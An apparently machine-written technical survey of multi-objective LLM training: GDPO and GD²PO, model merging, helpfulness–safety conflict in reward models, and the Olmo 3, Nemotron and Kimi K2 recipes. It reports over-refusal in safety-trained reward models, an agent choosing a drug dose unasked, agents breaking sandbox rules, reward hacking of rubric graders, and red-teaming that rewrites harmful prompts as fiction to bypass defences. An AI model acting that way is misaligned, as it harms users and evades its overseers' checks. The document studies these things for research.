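A weighted sum also depends on the scale of each reward. If the safety model's scores were ten times as large, the equally weighted totals would be 0.95 for the detailed answer, 2.48 for the general explanation and 4.55 for the refusal. The refusal would score highest by a wide margin, even though the developer still considered the goals equally important.

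GDPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO, avoids this problem. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as calculating GRPO's advantages separately for each goal, then taking their weighted sum. Multiplying all the safety scores by ten doesn't change the result.

The table compares ordinary GRPO on the summed reward with GDPO, using equal weights. GDPO also rescales the totals across a whole batch of prompts, which the table leaves out.

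| Answer | Helpfulness advantage | Safety advantage | GDPO total | GRPO on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.27 | −1.17 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| General explanation | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1.41 |
| Refusal | −1.17 | 1.27 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The summed scores are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.50. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is so small that a difference of 0.05 becomes a strong push away from the general explanation. GDPO keeps the push small because it compares each goal's scores before adding them together, when they would cancel out.

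Normalising each goal's scores separately can exaggerate small differences. If three answers have safety scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, all three are safe, but dividing by the standard deviation gives these gaps as much weight as large differences in helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues also object that GDPO can't distinguish an answer with strong but opposite advantages from one on which the rewards agree that it is average, since both have totals near zero. Their own method, GD²PO, drops answers on which the rewards conflict. One version drops any answer with a positive advantage on one goal and a negative advantage on another. A milder version drops an answer only if

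$$\frac{\left|\sum_k w_k a_k\right|}{\sum_k |w_k a_k|}$$

falls below a threshold, where $a_k$ is the advantage for goal $k$. The ratio is 1 if all the advantages have the same sign and close to 0 if they cancel. GD²PO then weakens the update for any prompt that has lost many of its answers.

In the cleaning-product example, both versions would drop the detailed answer and the refusal, whose ratios are about 0.04. That leaves only the general explanation, which is slightly below average on both goals, so the update pushes the model away from it. If it had scored 0.6 on both goals, GD²PO would have kept it with a positive advantage, and the model would have learned to give it. The filter favors answers that are above average on every goal, and it helps little when the group contains none. Liu and colleagues report that GD²PO outperforms GRPO and GDPO on tool use and on combining helpfulness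 with safety.

### Merging separately trained models

All the methods so far fix the balance between goals during training. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, postpones that decision. As *Preference Orchestrator* describes it, the developer trains a separate expert model for each goal and averages the experts according to the user's preferences when the model is in use. The average is over the models' parameters:

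$$\theta = \sum_k w_k\, \theta_k.$$

When two models are merged equally, a parameter that is 0.2 in the helpfulness model and 0.6 in the safety model becomes 0.4. The developer can change the merging weights quickly, whereas changing the weights in a reward requires training again. Merging requires one training run for each goal. A related method, MOD, combines the models' predictions instead of their parameters.

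Merging avoids conflicts between training signals, since each expert learns from only one. But neither expert learns how to satisfy both goals in the same answer. If one expert always gives the detailed answer about cleaning products and the other always refuses, the merged model could give the general explanation, but it could just as easily alternate between detailed answers and refusals. Averaging two networks' parameters doesn't simply average their behaviour, so a developer has to test the merged model.

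### Conflict inside reward models

How much the choice of method matters depends on how often the goals conflict. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied this conflict more closely, using the same data, in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained each of six small language models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, as a reward model for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both together. Three runs of each combination gave 54 reward models.

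They then counted the test questions that at least one of the two single-goal models answered correctly and measured what share of these the mixed model also got right. The share averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on safety tests. Mixing looks less harmful when judged by the models' ordinary accuracy than by these figures, which seem to suggest that it destroys nearly half of what the single-goal models learned. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the accuracies that Tanwar and Atanasova report for individual tests.

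| Test | Helpfulness only | Safety only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, prompts to refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, prompts to answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, easy comparisons | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, misleading "neighbour" answers | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | 51.3% | 43.9% | 50.3% |
| Average of 8 safety tests | 30.5% | 70.8% | 60.6% |

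On the helpfulness tests, the mixed models were only one point less accurate than the helpfulness models. On the safety tests, they were about ten points less accurate than the safety models, but those models had largely learned to prefer refusals whatever the request. On XSTest, which requires a reward model to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, the mixed models averaged 75% across the two kinds of prompt, while the helpfulness models and the safety models each averaged about 52%.

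The retention figures also count a bias as knowledge if it happens to raise a test score. LLMBar pairs an answer that follows the instructions with a more attractive one that doesn't. The safety models did well on it, but on the easy AlpacaEval comparisons they chose the worse answer 82% of the time. They are probably biased against polished answers in general, which helps on LLMBar. A mixed model that loses this bias gets a lower retention score without having become worse at judging answers. On tests with two options, a reward model that guessed at random would retain 50%.

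All three kinds of model learned little about factuality. They averaged between 27% and 33% on the RewardBench 2 factuality questions, where guessing scores 25%.

For each goal, Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the 10% of neurons (the individual units of the network) that were most active on that goal's data. About half of the neurons in the combined set were important for both goals, compared with 30% in random selections. Switching off these shared neurons reduced the mixed models' accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons linked to only one goal reduced it by at most 1.2 points.

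To test whether the shared neurons had the same function for both goals, the researchers copied the neurons' activity into the mixed model from a model trained only for helpfulness and from one trained only for safety. They scored +1 if the two copies changed the results in the same direction and −1 if they changed them in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on safety tests, against +0.38 for random neurons, so the two goals seem to compete there. On helpfulness tests it was −0.04, which is too close to zero to show much.

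Other results from switching off neurons are harder to interpret. When the researchers switched off the safety models' most active neurons, accuracy fell on prompts the models should refuse but rose on those they should answer. They conclude that neurons for one goal inhibit the other. But accuracies well above 50% tended to fall and those well below it tended to rise, which would also happen if the damaged models were choosing more at random.

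The models were tiny by current standards, and the conflict may shrink with size. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed models' accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons was about 6 points below the average of the single-goal models at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models didn't show such a steady trend. All the results come from one dataset, whose safety labels tend to reward evasive answers, so part of the conflict could come from how Anthropic collected those labels rather than from the goals themselves.

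### Agents that stayed safe

In chatbots, training for one goal often undoes earlier training for another, and further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a different pattern in agents, where safety mostly means carrying out legitimate requests without causing damage.

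The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks an agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B chose 1,500 mg itself and changed the prescription. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose. Language models graded each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut trained four models using DPO, with one grader supplying the training data and another evaluating the results.

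The main measure compares safety after training on safety and then helpfulness ($S_{SH}$) with safety after training only on safety ($S_S$) or only on helpfulness ($S_H$):

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{SH} - S_H}{S_S - S_H}.$$

When safety training came first, the average was 0.84, on a scale where 0 means that helpfulness training completely undid the safety training and 1 means that it left safety unchanged. When helpfulness training came first, safety training removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at two settings of the KL penalty.

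This persistence is good news for a developer who worries that later training will erode safety, but less so for one who hopes to correct an overly cautious model. Plaut hasn't ruled out that persistence was high only because the helpfulness training was ineffective. The study covers one set of tasks, one training method and models with no more than 14 billion parameters.

In the same experiments, models that gained more on safety or helpfulness tended to lose more on the other ($R^2 = 0.77$ between the two changes, across all the trained models). Training for both at once followed the same trend. The tasks don't require this trade-off, because an agent can get full marks for both if it uses its tools to find a safe approach and then completes the task. The training data included attempts by GPT‑5.1, which averaged about 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness according to one of the graders.

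The line therefore shows what this training achieved, and better results were possible. For the combined training, Plaut kept only pairs in which one attempt's average score was at least two points higher than the other's. This left far fewer examples than for either goal alone, which may explain the disappointing result. Averaging also weights the two scores equally, so a safe but useless attempt can get the same score as a dangerous but effective one.

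### Whether the prompts cause the trade-off

Huang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to the prompts. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt and graded them on both goals. On prompts from a safety dataset, over 30% of the answers got the lowest mark for helpfulness, and sampling more answers didn't raise the best marks. They conclude that such prompts limit how well any answer can do on both goals, so the training data lack answers that do well on both.

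Their remedy, called MORA, rewrites the prompts:

1. Find prompts on which the model's answers score poorly for one goal, such as helpfulness.
2. Have a language model combine each one with a prompt that emphasises the missing goal, in several versions.
3. Sample answers to every version and score them for each goal separately.
4. Keep the version with the largest gap between a good answer that meets the requirements for the other goals and a poor one that doesn't, and use these two answers as a DPO pair.

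For example, a request for a phishing email could become a request from an office manager who wants to teach staff how to recognise one. A refusal or a ready-to-send phishing email would then be a poor answer, while a list of warning signs would be safe and useful. Training on the pair teaches the model to look for such an answer. MORA improved results on individual goals by 5% to 12.4% when Huang and colleagues trained for one goal after another, and the average gain was 4.6% when they trained for all the goals at once.

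These gains suggest that missing examples are part of the problem, but the sampling experiment doesn't establish that the prompts are the cause. All the samples came from the same model, and 64 attempts won't reveal a good answer that the model hardly ever writes. OpenAI's safe-completion training made answers to malicious prompts more helpful without rewriting the prompts, so at least some of the limit comes from the model.

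The difficulty of satisfying both helpfulness and safety also comes partly from the developer's content policy. A user who asks for a phishing email to send to a stranger wants something the developer has decided to withhold, and no amount of training data will produce an answer that satisfies both of them. MORA avoids this conflict by rewriting the prompt into a different request, which helps the model with borderline questions, but the developer still has to decide which goal comes first for the original request.

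## How far the goal determines the method

Once a developer has decided which goal comes first, they must decide how to train for it. The separate-methods view is that each goal needs its own training method. The shared-methods view is that the goal determines only who or what supplies the signal, and the same few algorithms serve every goal.

The methods described so far differ by goal mainly in how they produce the training signal. Safety has rule-based rewards, factuality has claim checkers, and character training has comparisons with a written persona. Nearly all of these produce either a score for PPO or GRPO or a set of pairs for DPO. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) accordingly treats learning from human feedback, from verifiers and from rubrics as one procedure with different rewards.

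If the separate-methods view is right, complete training recipes should use different algorithms for different goals, and changing the algorithm while keeping the signal should hurt some goals more than others. If the shared-methods view is right, recipes should combine the goals in one training run, and changing the signal should change what the model learns even when the algorithm stays the same. Recipes are weaker evidence than experiments that change the algorithm or the signal, because a company may use one algorithm for every goal simply because its engineers have already built it.

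### Verifiers for maths, code and instructions

Much of the reward in recent training recipes comes from verifiers, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), documents this approach unusually well because Ai2 publishes its training data along with its models.

For maths, a program normalises the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer using SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, so 0.5 and 1/2 should count as equal. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

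For code, the verifier runs the program on test cases. Ai2's researchers tried rewarding the share of tests passed and rewarding only programs that passed every test. The tests themselves can be wrong. For several datasets, the researchers generated a solution and a set of tests for each problem, then ran the solution on the tests. If it passed more than 80% of them, they kept the problem and deleted the tests it failed. This removes faulty tests, but if the solution has a bug, it also removes valid tests that expose the bug.

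Small functions check whether an answer follows instructions such as "use fewer than 200 words". An Olmo 3 training prompt has up to five such constraints, and an answer earns a reward of 1 only if it meets them all. A model that meets each of five independent constraints 90% of the time earns the reward 59% of the time. Code can't check an instruction such as "make it sound hopeful". *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes a Moonshot AI model, uses a language model judge for such instructions. It also adds a separate check for false claims in answers about having followed an instruction.

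GRPO provides no training signal when every answer to a problem receives the same reward, so Ai2's researchers removed problems that their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model already solved in more than five of eight attempts.

### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The table groups its main training prompts by goal. This grouping is an interpretation and leaves out smaller and mixed sources.

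| Goal | Tasks | Reward in the last stage | Fine-tuning prompts | DPO prompts | Reinforcement learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, as right answers | Maths | Match with a reference answer, 0 or 1 | 270,000 | 27,000 | 64,000 |
| Helpfulness | Code | Test results | 329,000 | 42,000 | 20,000 |
| Helpfulness and style | Checkable instructions | All constraints met, 0 or 1 | 137,000 | 42,000 | 38,000 |
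| Helpfulness | General chat | Language model's score from 0 to 1 | 310,000 | 31,000 | 50,000 |
| Safety | Harmful and borderline requests | None | 110,000 | 27,000 | 0 |

The DPO pairs come from the same few sources whatever the goal. In many pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters. In others, GPT-4.1 judged several models' answers, and the researchers used the worst as the rejected one. In the chat data, they also filtered for style by limiting the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens.

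The last stage also uses the same algorithm for every goal. The researchers dropped the KL penalty for all tasks, including chat, where a fallible judge supplies the reward. They report that this caused no overoptimisation. However, when they trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for about three times as long, its score on a test of instruction following rose by 20 points, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2% to 69.1%. It seems plausible that the win rate fell because the model drifted somewhat from the answers that chat judges rate highly.

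Safety is the only goal in the table without prompts in the last stage. The Instruct models may not have needed them, since they already scored about 90% on safety after supervised fine-tuning and stayed within a few points of that. But the longer run raised the reasoning model's safety score from 68.8% to 83.6% without any prompts from the safety datasets. A goal can evidently improve without a signal of its own, though it's unclear why safety did here.

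By contrast, scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning for both model sizes in both versions, from 20.7% to 14.1% in the worst case. Apart from maths, the closest thing to a factuality signal in the reinforcement learning stage is a set of about 12,000 exam questions with reference answers.

### Nemotron 3

NVIDIA changed its training recipe for the Nemotron models in less than a year. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on many environments at once (each a kind of task with a way of scoring it), and then RLHF as a separate stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also puts RLHF last, to improve the quality of interaction, but gives software engineering its own stage because attempts at these tasks take much longer and would have held up the rest.

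*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts safety and chat into the same stage as maths and code. It calls this stage RLVR, a loose use of "verifiable", since no program can verify most chat. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), RLVR and RLHF run together, and the system sends each answer to a verifier or a reward model depending on the task. The choice of scorer, rather than the training stage, thus now separates human preference from verification.

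*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on tasks from all environments at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) than training in stages, which often made some abilities worse.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has the clearest account of the preference data. The table combines it with the account of Nemotron 3.5.

| Goal | Source of the signal | Form | Use |
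|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, checkable tasks | Tests and known answers | Often right or wrong | Reward |
| Helpfulness, open-ended | HelpSteer3 annotators (40,476 comparisons) and part of a set of about 140,000 LMArena votes | Comparisons | Reward, through a reward model |
| Safety | Synthetic data, size not given | Not stated | Reward |
| Factuality | Agreement among model answers to questions about company filings | Keep or drop | Filtering, then fine-tuning or reward |
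| Style | A formula that favours shorter answers of sufficient quality | Adjustment to the score | Reward |

The reward model is a large language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt, so a group of 16 would need 120 comparisons. People supplied some of its training data, but they couldn't supply all these comparisons.

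### Kimi K2

Moonshot's recipe also uses reinforcement learning for every goal, but the model being trained judges much of its own work.

| Goal | Source of the signal | Form | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, checkable tasks | Reference answers, unit tests and instruction checks | Mostly pass or fail | Reward |
| Helpfulness, tool use | A judge model with a rubric for each task | Keep or drop | Selection for fine-tuning (tens of thousands of examples) |
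| Helpfulness, open-ended | The model itself, guided by rubrics | Comparisons | Reward |
| Safety | A judge model with a rubric | Pass or fail | Reward |
| Factuality | A judge model that finds claims without support in the context | A verdict on each sentence | Reward |
| Style | Code for length and format, rubrics for the rest | Pass or fail, and comparisons | Reward |

For safety, people write the first prompts, which cover risks such as violence and fraud. An attack model then rewrites them as role-play, fiction or academic questions until the judge decides that one has got past the target model's defences. For factuality, the judge looks for evidence only in the context, so the signal measures groundedness rather than truth.

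For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 writes several answers and then ranks them by comparing pairs. Some of its rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. A model that judges quality poorly could reward its own bad answers. To counter this, Moonshot keeps training the judging side of the model on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that better judgement there carries over to creative writing. This training may make the judge more careful, but it's hard to see how it would teach the judge to recognise a good poem.

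### Where people still compare answers

In InstructGPT, people ranked the answers for every goal. By 2024, language models did much of this work in open recipes. Tulu 3, an Ai2 recipe from that year, and its successor OLMo 2 both used a language model judge to build preference pairs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same three stages that Olmo 3 later used: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. But OLMo 2's verifiers covered only maths and checkable instructions, whereas Olmo 3's last stage also rewards code and general chat. The number of tasks with an automatic scorer has therefore changed more since 2024 than the algorithms have.

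Developers now use human comparisons mainly for tasks that no verifier can check. NVIDIA still uses them to train its reward model for open-ended requests. Moonshot used them, at least in part, to teach Kimi K2 to judge answers before the model began judging its own. Ai2 applies ranking-based selection to whole models instead of individual answers. Its researchers put questions to candidate versions of Olmo 3 Instruct and read the answers. They almost always preferred the versions trained with the limit on length differences, and chose them for their usability because they were more direct, even though they did worse on maths tests.

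People have mostly moved from judging answers to writing the standards for judging them, such as rubrics, unit tests, exam answers and the first safety prompts. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) says reinforcement learning with rubrics is becoming the default for open-ended tasks. Written standards introduce their own errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cases in which the grader gave full credit to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

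Some human judgement also enters training indirectly, through other models. Olmo 3 was trained on answers from Qwen3 and judgements from GPT-4.1, and the developers of those models have not published the preference data they used. A training recipe can therefore include no new human comparisons and still depend on thousands that other developers collected.

Even these fairly open recipes omit some details. *Kimi K2* describes its preference data only as open-source and in-house datasets, and does not give the number of prompts used for its safety and groundedness signals. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* names its preference datasets but does not give the share of each. All three developers also release their models' parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable tables of training data for their main chatbots, so outsiders cannot tell whether their recipes are similar.

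### Changing the signal or the algorithm

Ai2's researchers kept DPO and varied the preference data. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter development version of Olmo 3 Instruct. The average covers nine tests, including the three listed.

| Preference data | Average | Maths (MATH) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 23.8 | 83.2 |
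| Data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 71.3 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 | 72.2 | 47.5 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weaker models added and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 82.3 |
| Large model's answer over small model's | 57.6 | 79.1 | 46.1 | 78.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 | 80.0 | 49.8 | 83.0 |

With the loss unchanged, the data determined which abilities improved, as the shared-methods view predicts. Pairs based on model size raised the maths score by nearly 14 points and lowered the instruction score by nearly 5, while the best judged pairs raised the maths score by 7 and barely changed the instruction score. A better judge and better models didn't help until the researchers made the rejected answers worse, presumably because the newer models were all so good that the two answers in a pair hardly differed.

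The paper's evidence that the two kinds of data complement each other is weaker than its averages suggest. About 70% of the combined data's lead over size-based pairs comes from one reasoning test, BigBench-Hard. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to about 1.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Training only on checkable instructions made the model better at following them but worse at chat. Training on all the tasks together, with the same algorithm, produced a model that followed instructions about as well and stayed good at chat. A verifier that counts words will accept a bad answer of the right length, so another signal has to reward answers that people would want to read.

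*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes one algorithm in five separate runs, on software engineering, written constraints, tool use, charts and documents. The settings differed somewhat. For example, the software run had twice the peak learning rate of the others. The larger difference was in the rewards. An agent using tools normally earns the share $c$ of required criteria that it meets, minus a deduction for forbidden content. If it causes a side effect that nobody requested, or leaves the simulated world in a forbidden state, the reward becomes

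$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25.$$

An agent that causes such a side effect thus earns 0 if it meets every criterion and −0.125 if it meets half of them. An agent that tries to break into the system that runs the simulation earns −0.25 whatever else it does. The rule enforces a safety goal without a safety algorithm, since the agent that repaired the right file and then used a password it had found to repair something else would gain nothing from its good work.

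Other experiments keep the signal and change the method. Ai2's researchers had used answers from Qwen3 32B as the preferred half of their DPO pairs for the reasoning model. When they used those answers alone for further supervised fine-tuning, the model's average score on ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5, with losses on every test. DPO on the full pairs, from the same starting point, raised the average to 72.9. The method therefore mattered a great deal, although DPO also had the extra information in the rejected answers. The result doesn't tie a method to a goal, since the further fine-tuning lowered scores in maths, code and general knowledge alike, probably because the model had already learned from better examples.

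A further comparison fits the separate-methods view better, but the two methods were trained on different signals. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO lowered the instruction score from 77.9 to 75.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 82.8. On a coding test, DPO gained 7.3 points and reinforcement learning only 2.9. The DPO pairs rewarded sounding like a larger model, while the reinforcement learning reward came from functions that check whether responses follow instructions. DPO might have done just as well with pairs chosen by those same functions. Each result also comes from a single run.

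Rubrics offer a cleaner test, because the same list of criteria can be used in quite different methods. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, the model writes an answer from the prompt alone. A copy of the model with the rubric added to its prompt then gives its probabilities for each next token in that answer, and the model trains towards those probabilities, without a judge grading the answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tested a rubric-based reward model with 4 billion parameters and found that training with it produced better models overall than training with 8-billion-parameter rivals, under both DPO and GRPO. A reward model's advantage doesn't always carry over between methods, though. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the best reward model for best-of-n was almost useless for PPO.

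On balance, the evidence favours the shared-methods view, though a signal good enough for one method can fail in another. None of these experiments tests that view directly, which would require using every method to train on comparable signals for each of the four goals.

### Properties that could explain the pattern

If the goal doesn't dictate the algorithm, five other properties seem relevant to why developers treat the goals differently. When a verifier exists, it can supply the reward. When there is no verifier but ordinary people can judge the output, human comparisons should work. When a rare error would be very harmful, the signal should reflect severity. When people disagree, a single reward will average their tastes. When good examples already exist, a model can imitate them.

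*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* argues that a plain comparison is enough to indicate the general direction of a preference, but that finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning, or expressing a stylistic requirement, takes more detailed feedback. In its analysis of HelpSteer3, binary choices contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference, and scores and comments added little. This is almost inevitable, since the target was itself a preference. The comments were more useful for explaining how strong a preference was and why annotators disagreed.

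The table applies the five properties to the goals, with helpfulness split in two. The entries are rough judgements, and bold type marks where practice differs from the expectation.

| Goal | Can a non-expert judge? | Is there a checker? | Cost of a rare error | Agreement | Good examples? | Expected use | Practice in the recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, checkable tasks | Often not | Yes | Usually low | High | Many | Verifier as reward | As expected, but **model size decides many DPO pairs** |
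| Helpfulness, open-ended | Usually | No | Usually low | Moderate | Many | Human comparisons as reward | **Mostly model judges** |
| Safety | With a written policy | Partly | Can be very high | Moderate | Yes | Imitation, plus a reward that reflects severity | **No reward in Olmo 3, pass or fail in Kimi K2** |
| Factuality | Often not | Where a source exists | Depends on the subject | Poor guide to truth | Where a source exists | Checker as reward | Groundedness judge in Kimi K2, **little in Olmo 3** |
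| Style | Yes | For length and format | Low | Depends on taste | Many | Imitation and filtering | Filtering in Olmo 3, **reward in Nemotron** |

Ai2's use of model size as the preference signal for maths and code is odd, because it had verifiers that could have picked the correct answers. A small model's answer may be worse in many ways, and a model trained with DPO can learn from all of them, including weaknesses that no test detects. But the approach is hard to control. Adding more coding prompts to the DPO data made the model worse at coding, so the subject of a prompt was a poor guide to what the model would learn from it.

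People judge open-ended help too slowly for reinforcement learning, which needs a judgement on every new answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that training Nemotron 3 Super involved 1.2 million attempts in 21 kinds of environment. At one minute each, a person would need 20,000 hours to judge them. Developers therefore use models as judges, even though people may judge better.

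NVIDIA's reward for short answers doesn't fit the expectation, because a shorter answer isn't always better. Giving the bonus only to answers of sufficient quality reduces this problem, since a useless one-word reply earns no bonus.

The treatment of safety is more worrying, because a pass-or-fail label ignores severity. Rubrics could express severity, and the instructions that Gunjal and colleagues give for writing them class safety checks and critical facts as essential and style as optional. They add that leaving out an essential point "invalidates the response". Under their formula, however, an answer that omits the warning in the painkiller rubric loses only 1.0 of the 2.9 available points, and it can keep the rest for being prompt, reassuring without falsehood and helpful about alternatives. The tool-use reward for Nemotron 3.5 comes closer to what safety requires, because one serious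 breach cancels everything else.

Factuality may get so little attention because claims are slow to check. A claim checker takes far longer than a program that checks a sum, and both yield one reward per answer. Developers have therefore trained most heavily on the truths that are quickest to check, which are not necessarily the ones users most need. A model can get much better at maths while still giving the wrong answer about the blood pressure tablets.
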